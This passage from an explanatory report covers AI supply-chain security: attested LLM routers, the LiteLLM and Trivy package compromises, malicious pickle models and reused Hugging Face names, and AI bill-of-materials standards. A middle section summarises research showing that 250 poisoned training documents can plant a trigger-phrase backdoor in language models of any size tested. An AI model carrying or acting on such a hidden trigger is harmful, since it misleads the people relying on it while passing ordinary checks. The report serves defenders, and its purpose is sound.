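2. The customer reviews the code, builds it and confirms that the result has the same measurement. A small program on the customer's machine, the sidecar, stores that value.
3. At the start of each session, the sidecar sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing the measurement, that number and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
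4. The sidecar checks the signature against the hardware maker's key and compares all three values. The random number rules out an old statement, and the certificate rules out a genuine statement from some other machine.
5. If any check fails, the sidecar sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the prompt over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The host tells the enclave which provider and account to use, but only by name. The enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of its measured code, so the host cannot redirect the prompt to an address of its own.
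7. The enclave forwards the prompt and the reply without changing them, and gives the host only token counts, timing and similar figures for billing.

Step 5 is the main difference from earlier attested routers, which let customers verify the software only after sending the prompt. By then, a dishonest router would already have read the prompt.

All four kinds of attack in Liu and colleagues' study worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. Xie and colleagues designed both AEGIS and the tests, but the result follows from how AEGIS works, since the host never has readable text to copy or alter. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the protection added 2. The total delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, and opening each new session took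 another 12 milliseconds. Replies from three real providers took about a second, so most customers would not notice the delay.

The customer still has to trust the review in step 2, because a measurement identifies code but doesn't show that it is harmless. Xie and colleagues kept the part that needs review to 851 lines. In a trial, the coding agent Codex found eight of ten planted faults and Claude Code found all ten, though a malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully.

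Customers must also trust the hardware maker, the organisations that issue web certificates, and the provider at the other end. The host still stores the provider keys, so an intruder there could steal them, as in the gateway break-ins that Microsoft investigated. The size and timing of each piece of a reply are also visible on the host and can reveal the conversation's topic. The enclave repackages replies before they reach the customer, which removes any padding the provider added. Xie and colleagues suggest building padding into the enclave, where the operator could not switch it off, but they have not done so.

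A break-in at NEAR AI showed the risk of running more software in the protected path. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference server, on one of the company's machines. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. Attestation can confirm that a machine runs a particular release of SGLang, but not that the release is free of such flaws. To prove which model it runs, a host has to attest an inference server, which has much more code to review than a router's 851 lines.

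## Case reports of poisoned packages, models and datasets

The SGLang flaw behind the NEAR AI break-in was a programming mistake, but attackers also plant malicious code in components. In 2026 they did this twice to LiteLLM, the gateway software that other attackers broke into on running servers. Both times, developers who installed the newest version got a program that stole their credentials. Attackers can also poison models and datasets, in ways that don't work on ordinary packages.

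### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing credentials

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each new version. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

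On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release. They also pointed 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in builds on GitHub, to malicious commits. A tag is a readable label, such as a version number, for a commit, which is an exact snapshot of the code with its own hash. Anyone with enough access can point an existing tag to a different commit. Builds that requested trivy-action by version number therefore ran the attackers' code, even though nobody had changed their settings. The altered script collected credentials and then ran the real scan, so developers saw the output they expected.

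LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further weaknesses: all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. The compromised copy of Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although a scanner doesn't need them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, wrote this three days after the attack and called it their present understanding. PyPI's later report also traces the credential theft to Trivy.

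### Two versions and a few hours

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and the public source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine could trigger the theft, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

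According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys for logging in to remote machines, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers. The code encrypted all this and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* recounts that a bug exposed the attack: the malicious code kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch was the first to report the package to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and that someone using the project owner's account closed the discussion.

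Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours 32 minutes, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure is more credible. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it divides the period into 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and 1 hour 12 minutes after it. Counting from 10:39, the first report arrived at about 11:58, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had passed. LiteLLM advised users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, by which time the packages had been permanently removed.

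The download counts differ too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an early figure of more than 40,000, and PyPI later counted over 119,000. Neither is a number of victims, because one company's build machines may download the same package hundreds of times a day. PyPI used its count to estimate how many installations had accepted whatever version was newest. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, which gives:

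share taking the newest version = 119,000 / (152 minutes × 1,700) ≈ 46%

PyPI estimates the share at 40% to 50%. The other installations were presumably pinned, meaning the installer was set to fetch one particular version of LiteLLM. The calculation spreads a week's installations evenly across the week. The attack happened during European working hours on a Tuesday, when installations are probably above average, so the true share may have been somewhat lower.

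### The charges in Australia

On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police consider them "principal participants" in TeamPCP, the group that investigators blame for the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. The malware in the Trivy attack contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security notes that such a label could be deliberately misleading, but finds the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

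*Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) quotes police estimates that the group's whole campaign potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole more than 500,000 credentials. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a larger number of organisations for the LiteLLM releases alone. The two estimates must be based on different counts, and both describe possible victims. In a public post cited by Vicens, a Google analyst said that TeamPCP is more a community of skilled individuals than a single group, so the two arrests may not have ended its activity.

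### What a parts list could answer on the first day

OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists LiteLLM's package identifier and the two bad versions in machine-readable form. If the online shop's gateway runs LiteLLM, the shop could match this entry against its SBOMs within minutes. It would also find copies of LiteLLM installed as indirect dependencies, for example through a framework for building agents.

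An AI bill of materials can also help rule out applications that an attack does not affect. In May, attackers poisoned a Python package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that users were not affected, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's API directly and does not use the package. An organization with complete bills of materials could check each of its own applications for the package and focus on those that use it.

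An SBOM usually describes a finished application, though, and doesn't cover a programmer's laptop or a temporary build machine that installed the newest LiteLLM to run one test. If the shop's build fetches a new version each time, last week's list may also be wrong today. To help with these cases, LiteLLM published scripts from its users that search build logs for the two versions.

Defenders still have work to do after finding a match in an SBOM. Datadog Security Labs advises them to assume that attackers stole every credential on any machine that installed a bad version, and to look for anything the attackers left running. The SBOM shows which machines to examine but not which credentials were on them.

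### The October release that LiteLLM's own pipeline signed

After March, LiteLLM adopted short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and began signing its Docker images. On 21 October, attackers still released a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM acknowledges that this time its own pipeline built, signed and published it.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed only permission to propose code changes, but the token gave access to every repository. GitHub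 issues such tokens after the second login step, so the attacker did not have to pass it.

The attacker then collected tokens from two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release repository, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Restoring the device requirement might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove it.

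| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attackers published | Direct upload with stolen PyPI credentials | LiteLLM's own pipeline, with stolen GitHub tokens |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

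The October download count comes from Wiz. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. LLMjacking usually begins this way. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

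A signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a file, and the genuine pipeline had signed this one. The file's hash would also have matched the one PyPI published. The evidence came from comparing the package with the public source code. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a line in the package's build settings that appeared in no public commit. The tag for version 1.107.0 also pointed to code labelled 1.108.0. The attacker had made the pipeline fetch the package from a different repository, so build provenance might also have exposed the attack, but only if somebody had compared the recorded repository with the expected one.

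Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to malicious images. Operators who followed "main-stable" to avoid untested releases could still have received a malicious image. If the shop's bill of materials recorded only that label, its staff could not tell which image had been running that afternoon.

### Model files that run code when loaded

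The shop's small model could have contained malicious code even if every software package was clean. Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading an untrusted file can run an attacker's code.

*Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform* (2025), by the security company ReversingLabs, describes two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets. Loading either one opened a connection that gave a stranger control of the machine. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle instructions but did not flag these models. Their files used an unusual form of compression and were broken partway through. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached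 the damage. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than an active campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report.

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this route because its files contain a short description of the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions to carry out. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has loaded only plain data by default, unless the user overrides this restriction. Earlier versions offered the restriction as an option, but a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a crafted file bypass it, so safety depends on the version of the loading software as well as the file format.

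A model repository can contain unsafe code even if its weight file is safe. Some repositories include Python scripts that define an unusual model architecture, and a loading library will run them if the user gives permission. These scripts need the same review as any other code from an unknown source.

When a report like this comes out, an inventory that recorded each model's source and file format would let the shop find the named models and every other pickle file it still loads. Checking hashes would not flag the models ReversingLabs found, because they arrived exactly as their author had uploaded them.

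### An abandoned name with a new owner

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, another person may be able to register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Any application that still requests that name then downloads the new model.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, shows how abandoned Hugging Face account names can be used to distribute malicious models. The researchers looked for models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered although the original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to the researchers, and deployed the models through the two services. In both cases they gained access to the environment in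 which the model ran. Google has since begun checking daily for models whose owners have disappeared.

An account transfer carries a similar risk. Hugging Face normally redirects requests for a model's old name to its new one, which keeps old applications working. If somebody else registers the old name, the redirect stops and requests go to that person's account. By then, a developer may have been downloading the model successfully for years and have no reason to check the address again.

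In the demonstration, the cloud services trusted a name without confirming that it still belonged to the same owner. This is not evidence that criminals have used the method. Access also depended on code in the model files, so a loader that accepted only safetensors would have prevented it, but the application would still have used a stranger's model.

The name in a bill of materials would still match after the switch, but the recorded hash would not, as with a model swapped on an open Ollama server. An inventory could also list every application that refers to the abandoned name, though somebody would first have to notice that the account had a new owner. Hugging Face keeps a commit hash for each version of a repository, and an application that requests a specific commit would get an error if the new owner's repository did not contain it.

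### A backdoor from 250 documents

In the last route, an attacker publishes text that a developer later includes in a training dataset. The model learns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This leaves no malicious code or altered file. A trigger phrase could make the shop's small model label a complaint as an ordinary delivery question, while it handled all other messages correctly.

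Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning larger models would require more documents because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

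Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random words. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it succeeded at every model size with 250.

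| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | About 12 billion | About 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. In fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This is relevant to the shop, which fine-tuned its model partly on a public dataset.

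Checking documents at random would be unlikely to find the poison. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 would have roughly a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one, and would have to read about 720,000 for a 50% chance. Automated filters can check every document and would probably catch the random words in this experiment, but an attacker seeking a subtler behaviour could write poisoned documents that look ordinary.

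Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made a model write faulty code or ignore its safety training might need more documents. The largest model tested was also small compared with commercial systems, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant at their scale. The researchers inserted the documents themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering, but could publish 250 web pages without help.

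An inventory that recorded each model's lineage would show an organization which models to retrain once someone else had discovered that a dataset was poisoned. The lineage would have to include the training data of any open-weight model the organization built on, and developers often do not publish that data. Until the discovery, the model file would pass every check of its name, publisher and hash, because the backdoor would be in the weights that the publisher meant to release.

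### Pins, scans, mirrors and delays

In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in other countries published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which they updated in March 2026. The guidance treats training data, models, software, infrastructure and outside services as parts of one supply chain. That scope suits these cases because in several of them someone made the same mistake of relying on a label that another person could move to different content, instead of pinning the content itself.

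| Component | Label that can change its meaning | What fixes the content |
|---|---|---|
| Python package | The package name alone | Version and file hash in a lock file |
| Build add-on, such as trivy-action | Version tag | Commit hash |
| Docker image | "latest" or "main-stable" | The image's own hash, called its digest |
| Model or dataset | Owner and name | Commit hash, plus the hash of each file |

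A lock file lists the exact packages an application needs. PyPI stresses that it must include hashes, but some tools record only names and versions. Pinning keeps whatever version the developer first chose, so someone who created a lock file at noon on 24 March could have locked in the malicious version of LiteLLM.

To reduce that danger, PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. This would have excluded both malicious LiteLLM releases and the version of the telephone software telnyx that TeamPCP poisoned on 27 March, which stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes, and a strict three-day delay would have left gateways open to the attackers who reportedly exploited LiteLLM's database flaw within 36 hours. PyPI therefore advises pairing the delay with a scanner that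 identifies security updates, and two common update tools let such updates through by default.

Waiting to install a new release works only if someone examines it in the meantime. In March, someone did so because the malware crashed a computer. Malware that didn't cause a crash might have gone undetected for more than three days, though security companies also scan new packages automatically.

An internal mirror, a company's own store of approved packages and models, gives staff one place to apply these checks. Machines install from the mirror instead of PyPI or Hugging Face, and staff add a new file only after comparing its hash and scanning it. The mirror's logs show which machines fetched a bad version, including short-lived build machines that no SBOM covers. The mirror also keeps a model available under the right name if the original account disappears. But it can keep serving a malicious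 file after PyPI has removed it, so staff have to delete withdrawn versions from the mirror too.

Scanners for model files look for instructions that could run code. They help sort through a large collection of old pickle files, but the two models ReversingLabs found show why the shop should not load a file just because its scan is clean. Accepting only safetensors files is a simpler rule, and staff can convert any other model they need on an isolated machine with no credentials.

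None of these controls detects a backdoor in weights that arrive exactly as the publisher released them. The shop can choose datasets from publishers that document their sources, and it can test the model on unusual inputs, though it is unlikely to guess the trigger. It can also limit what the model's output controls. If the small model only sorts messages, a triggered backdoor can send a complaint to the wrong queue, where a staff member may notice it. The same backdoor would cost the shop money if the model's label could approve a refund without another check.

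## What the published specifications say an AI bill of materials should record

Tracing a poisoned dataset requires a record of which models were trained on it. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the main guidance on what such a record should hold, a list of minimum elements. Suppliers can store those elements in the SPDX or CycloneDX file format. The list and both formats cover models and datasets but differ in how they treat the links between them, which a defender has to follow to trace a fault.

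### Fifty elements in seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group issued its voluntary list of what an AI bill of materials should record on 12 May 2026. Its experts worked on the list from August 2025 to February 2026, starting from the group's shared vision of June 2025, which had named only broad clusters of information. The French agency ANSSI's notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the list as concrete guidance on what people can reasonably expect of such a record.

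| Cluster | Elements | What it would hold for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool; how components depend on one another |
| System | 9 | The assistant's parts, its endpoints and the outside APIs it calls |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, hash, description and training |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identifier, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence |
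| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy and known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Scores for resisting manipulation; uptime and similar figures |

The working group intends these 50 elements to supplement an ordinary SBOM, but each of the 17 data fields in CISA's general minimum of July 2026 has a counterpart in the G7 list. Nine of those fields describe the record itself and eight describe a component. The remaining 33 elements cover information that an ordinary SBOM has no place for, such as where a dataset came from.

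The group considers all the clusters except the metadata equally important, but some are more useful than others for tracing. An uptime figure may help a customer choose a supplier, but it cannot show whether the supplier used a particular dataset.

### The elements a trace would use

A recall notice names a product, so a trace starts with identifiers. For each model, the G7 list includes at least one identifier that a program can look up, such as a package URL, a standard string that gives a component's source, name and version. The group's example of a dataset identifier is a web address, so the shop would also need the dataset's hash to know which copy it used.

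The hash of a model can cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts". Large models often come as several files, and the group does not specify which of them to hash. Two suppliers could therefore list different hashes for the same model. The shop can avoid this by recording each file's name and hash.

Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, how it was collected (by web crawling, for example), how it was later processed and labelled, and who created the dataset. If another model generated the data, provenance also covers how it did so. This information would help the shop judge a dataset before using it and recognise it if it later appears under another name.

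A model's training properties describe the techniques used to train it. The group's examples include supervised learning, fine-tuning stages and reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually given as a link to documentation. A defender would learn how the developer trained the model, but not necessarily on what data.

The data-flow element lists the system's endpoints, how data moves between components, and the APIs of outside services. After the prompt thefts that Dragos discovered, a company with these records could have found every application that sent prompts to a particular router, but not the hosts behind the router. A separate element covers how services log and use data, and a company can record a provider's promise not to keep prompts there.

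### What the G7 list leaves loose

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model needs to record which model it started from. The G7 list puts this in the model description, alongside the model's abilities, weaknesses, intended use and software packages. The company will probably write that description as a paragraph. If the developer later withdrew version 1.1 of the base model, the company would have to search its descriptions for every way an employee might have written the name, including "our usual small model".

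The metadata cluster has an element that would work better, because it can be used to record that one component is largely derived from another. The group explains it in terms of software, such as a program that another team has copied and changed, and does not mention models. The shop could still use it for its base model, but it cannot count on its suppliers to do the same.

No element explicitly links a model to its training data. A dataset's description can record that the dataset was used for fine-tuning without naming the model. A defender could therefore have a record of two models and two datasets that includes all 50 elements and still not know which dataset was used to train which model.

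The working group's "dataset dependency relationship" element does not link a model to its training or test data, despite its name. The group defines it as the software used to create and maintain the dataset, plus any other dataset from which that dataset largely derives. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable version of the list from a project called OpenRegTech, defines the same element as the link between a model and its training or test data. OpenRegTech's definition is more useful for tracing, but it differs from the group's. Two suppliers could therefore both follow "the G7 elements" and produce records that a search program cannot compare.

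The group considered adding an element for autonomy, or how far a system makes its own decisions. Its experts thought this could help in assessing the damage from a compromise, especially as agents spread, but they left it out and noted that jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently. OpenRegTech's version does mention autonomy, as a property of a model. In the G7 list, a model that only sorts messages could have nearly the same record as one whose labels determine which refunds are approved. The closest item in the list is a link to documentation about effects on decisions, given as an example under the system's inputs and outputs.

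The 13 model elements do not include the format of the weight file, which a defender could use to identify models that might run code when loaded. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares a security framework field by field with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and finds a similar gap in both formats. Neither explicitly calls for evidence such as the rules for loading a model or the results of probing it while it runs.

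Like CISA's fields, the G7 list leaves out credentials, although its data-flow element could remind staff which outside services a compromised gateway calls.

When a record's author doesn't have the model's file, as with the shop's hosted model, the working group says to mark the hash as unknown. This is honest, but the record then identifies the model only by labels that the provider controls.

All of this guidance is based on a consensus that government experts reached over about a year. The group reports no trial in which defenders used the elements to trace a real fault. It also states that a record alone is not enough, and that organisations must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

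### Two meanings of dependency

CISA refers readers to the G7 list for AI, but its own document defines a dependency more narrowly, as a component that another component needs to operate. Under that definition, the shop's inference server depends on its Python packages and the weight file. The fine-tuned model doesn't depend on the old support tickets or the base model's original file, because it can run without them, even though both shaped its behaviour.

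The narrow definition suits a flaw like Log4Shell, where the danger comes from code in the application. Poisoned data creates a backdoor during training, and the backdoor remains even if the shop later deletes every copy of the data. To trace the backdoor to that data, a defender needs the G7's wider relationship, in which one thing is largely derived from another.

CISA also allows authors to leave out files that are not code. It counts AI systems as components, so it presumably does not mean to exempt models, but a supplier could still read the exception as permission to omit weights and datasets.

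CISA is more precise than the G7 about missing information. It says an author should state whether a value is unknown or withheld. The shop would mark the hosted model's hash as unknown. The provider has the file, so its own record would have to either give the hash or state that it is withheld. Customers could then ask for a withheld hash, or treat the record as incomplete if they considered the hash essential.

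Both documents include the author's digital signature, which cannot show that the record is complete. CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components, which works for software packages because they leave recognisable code behind. No comparable tool can recover a full list of training datasets from a weight file, so customers have to trust the author much more.

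Hosted services change often, and CISA warns that issuing a new record for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a current snapshot through an API. If the model's provider offered this, the shop could save a snapshot each day and later find out when the model had changed.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX store the links

The G7 list leaves the choice of file format to suppliers. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, groups its fields into profiles, each for one purpose. The AI and Dataset profiles cover models and their data. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers developed these two profiles. The paper gives a total of 36 new fields, but its separate counts of 20 for the AI profile and 18 for the Dataset profile add up to 38. Only five of the AI fields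 and six of the dataset fields are required.

SPDX joins entries with named relationships, including "trainedOn", which connects a model to its training data, and "testedOn", which connects it to its test data. The G7 list lacks this link between models and data.

The SPDX relationship "hasDataFile" could also mislead a defender. It connects a program to a file that stores data for it, and SPDX gives an AI model file as one example. By definition, it does not imply a dependency. If a supplier used it to connect the shop's inference server to the small model, a search that followed only dependencies would reach the server but not the model.

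CycloneDX keeps more of the information inside the model's own entry. It lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with an attached model card, a structured description of the model's training, performance and limits. According to the documentation of SBoM, a programming library for the format, only components of this type may have a model card, and the card's design derives from a toolkit for Google's TensorFlow software.

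CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a sample record for a fictional text-to-speech model. The record lists the base model under "ancestors", in a section on the component's pedigree. The training dataset has its own entry, and the model card refers to it. But the sample contains no hash for either model or for the dataset, and the dataset's version is just "SNAPSHOT". A supplier who copied this pattern could show that a model used the dataset, but not which copy of it. CycloneDX has a field for hashes, so the supplier would only need to fill it in.

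The formats differ most in how they describe external services. CycloneDX has fields for an external API's endpoint addresses, its authentication requirements, and the kinds and direction of data passing through it. It can also record where a call crosses a trust boundary, such as when a shop sends data to a courier's systems.

SPDX version 3.1 adds a profile for services. SPDX describes the profile as covering the protection of customers' data, risks in a supplier's infrastructure and regulatory compliance. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for version 3.1 in January for testing, and warned that features might change before the final release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) adds that the number of relationship types rises from 59 to 76.

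| Fact to record | SPDX | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Entry under the AI profile | Component with a model card |
| A dataset | Entry under the Dataset profile | Component of type "data" |
| Which data trained the model | "trainedOn" relationship | Reference in the model card |
| Which model it came from | General relationships; dedicated support for fine-tuning planned for 3.1 | "Ancestors" in the pedigree section |
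| An outside API | Service profile in the 3.1 candidate | Entry under "services" |
| Formal standard with AI fields | Draft revision of ISO/IEC 5962 | ECMA-424, December 2025 |

CycloneDX and SPDX took different routes to formal approval, as the last row shows. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, including its machine-learning parts. The international standard for SPDX dates from 2021, before the AI fields existed, but a draft ISO/IEC revision includes both new profiles.

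CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, so the shop may receive one supplier's record in SPDX and another's in CycloneDX. Its search software has to treat a "trainedOn" relationship in SPDX and a dataset reference in a CycloneDX model card as the same fact. If a conversion program dropped either one, the record would still list every component, but the shop could not use it to trace the data.

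Creating the records is also still partly manual. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) found in July that tools for generating SPDX's AI records automatically were still scarce.

### How the SPDX fields came about

A working group began in 2021 to consider how SPDX could describe AI systems. By May 2024 it had held 82 weekly meetings, open to anyone, with 92 participants. Only 20 came to more than six meetings, so a fairly small core probably shaped most decisions. The group examined 103 candidate fields, many from existing ways of documenting models and datasets, and kept about a third of them.

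Rajbahadur and colleagues, who include members of the group, explain that it put adoption ahead of completeness. Practitioners objected to the amount of detail requested in early drafts because most organisations don't keep such information. Even the publishers of the well-known image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10 do not fully disclose their sources. The group therefore replaced a catalogue of possible biases with a single field for known bias.

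At a 2022 conference in Japan, people warned that tracking the lineage of models separately from the lineage of data would discourage adoption. As a compromise, the group merged the two into one field about how the data was collected. This made records easier to write but a model's ancestors harder to find. Rajbahadur and colleagues list better tracking of fine-tuning among the changes for version 3.1.

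They tested the fields in four ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with laws and ethical standards | Fields for 13 of 14 items that the EU AI Act requires in certain registrations |
| Comparison with published studies of industry needs | Fields for all 46 requirements |
| Interviews with ten practitioners outside the working group | A matching field for every suggestion except configuration and deployment |
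| Trial at a large software company, June to September 2024 | Fields for everything on its internal ethics and legal checklists |

The interviews were the most independent test of the proposed fields, because the practitioners described what they needed without seeing them. One executive called the tracing of algorithms and training sets "a general mystery across the industry". But the sample was only ten people, and the interviews ended in mid-2023, when far fewer companies were fine-tuning large open-weight models. The published list of the practitioners' suggestions has no entry for a model's parent.

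The two comparisons were easier tests to pass because Rajbahadur and colleagues checked whether some field could hold each piece of information, and a free-text field can hold almost anything. They acknowledge that the good result for medical-device rules came partly from general comment and description fields, which a program would struggle to search. Outside reviewers broadly approved of the comparison with industry needs, but said they would need more time to check it line by line.

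At the company, staff could fill in 40% of the fields for other developers' models automatically from web pages and services such as Hugging Face's API. The trial measured how well the fields served compliance paperwork. Nobody tested whether staff could find the models affected by a faulty dataset faster with the records than without them, which would have given direct evidence of whether the fields help in an emergency. The existing tests show that the fields can hold most of what practitioners and regulators wanted in 2024.

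### A record for the support assistant

Suppose the shop wrote this record on 1 September 2026. The names and values are invented, except for the gateway package, and the hashes are shortened.

| Entry | Identifier and version | Hash | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | support-labeller 3.2, 25 May 2026 | 7c1e… | Derived from the base model; trained on both datasets |
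| Base model | example-lab/small-base, commit 4ab9…, January 2026 | e05d… | Training data unknown |
| Old support tickets | Export of 1 March 2026 | 19b7… | Taken from the shop's own helpdesk |
| Public dataset | open-data/customer-questions, commit 81f3…, 11 May 2026 | c2a8… | Derived from an archive of forum posts |
| Hosted model | Provider's model name, version of 20 August 2026 | Unknown | Reached through the gateway; training data unknown |
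| Gateway package | LiteLLM 1.84.0, from PyPI | 5d60… | Needs Starlette and other packages |
| Courier's tracking API | Endpoint address, version 2 | None, because it is a service | Receives parcel numbers from the order-lookup tool |

A real record would also list the gateway's many indirect dependencies, the inference server, the document database, and the licences. It would begin with the shop's name as author, the date, and the tool that generated the file.

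In CycloneDX, the main part of the fine-tuned model's entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "bom-ref": "labeller-3.2",
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "support-labeller",
  "version": "3.2",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e…" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "small-base",
      "version": "4ab9…",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e05d…" }]
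    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [
        { "ref": "tickets-2026-03" },
        { "ref": "customer-questions-81f3" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The "ancestors" section identifies the base model and its exact file in a form that a program can search. Each "ref" points to an entry elsewhere in the record that gives a dataset's hash and source.

### Tracing a recalled dataset

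On 2 November, the publisher of the public dataset announces that an attacker slipped poisoned questions into it. Every version from 4 May to 19 May contains them.

The shop's staff search all their records for the dataset's name and find it in the assistant's record. The recorded commit dates from 11 May, so the shop used a poisoned copy. If the record had listed only the name and "SNAPSHOT", as CycloneDX's sample does, staff could not have known whether their copy was poisoned and would have had to assume it was.

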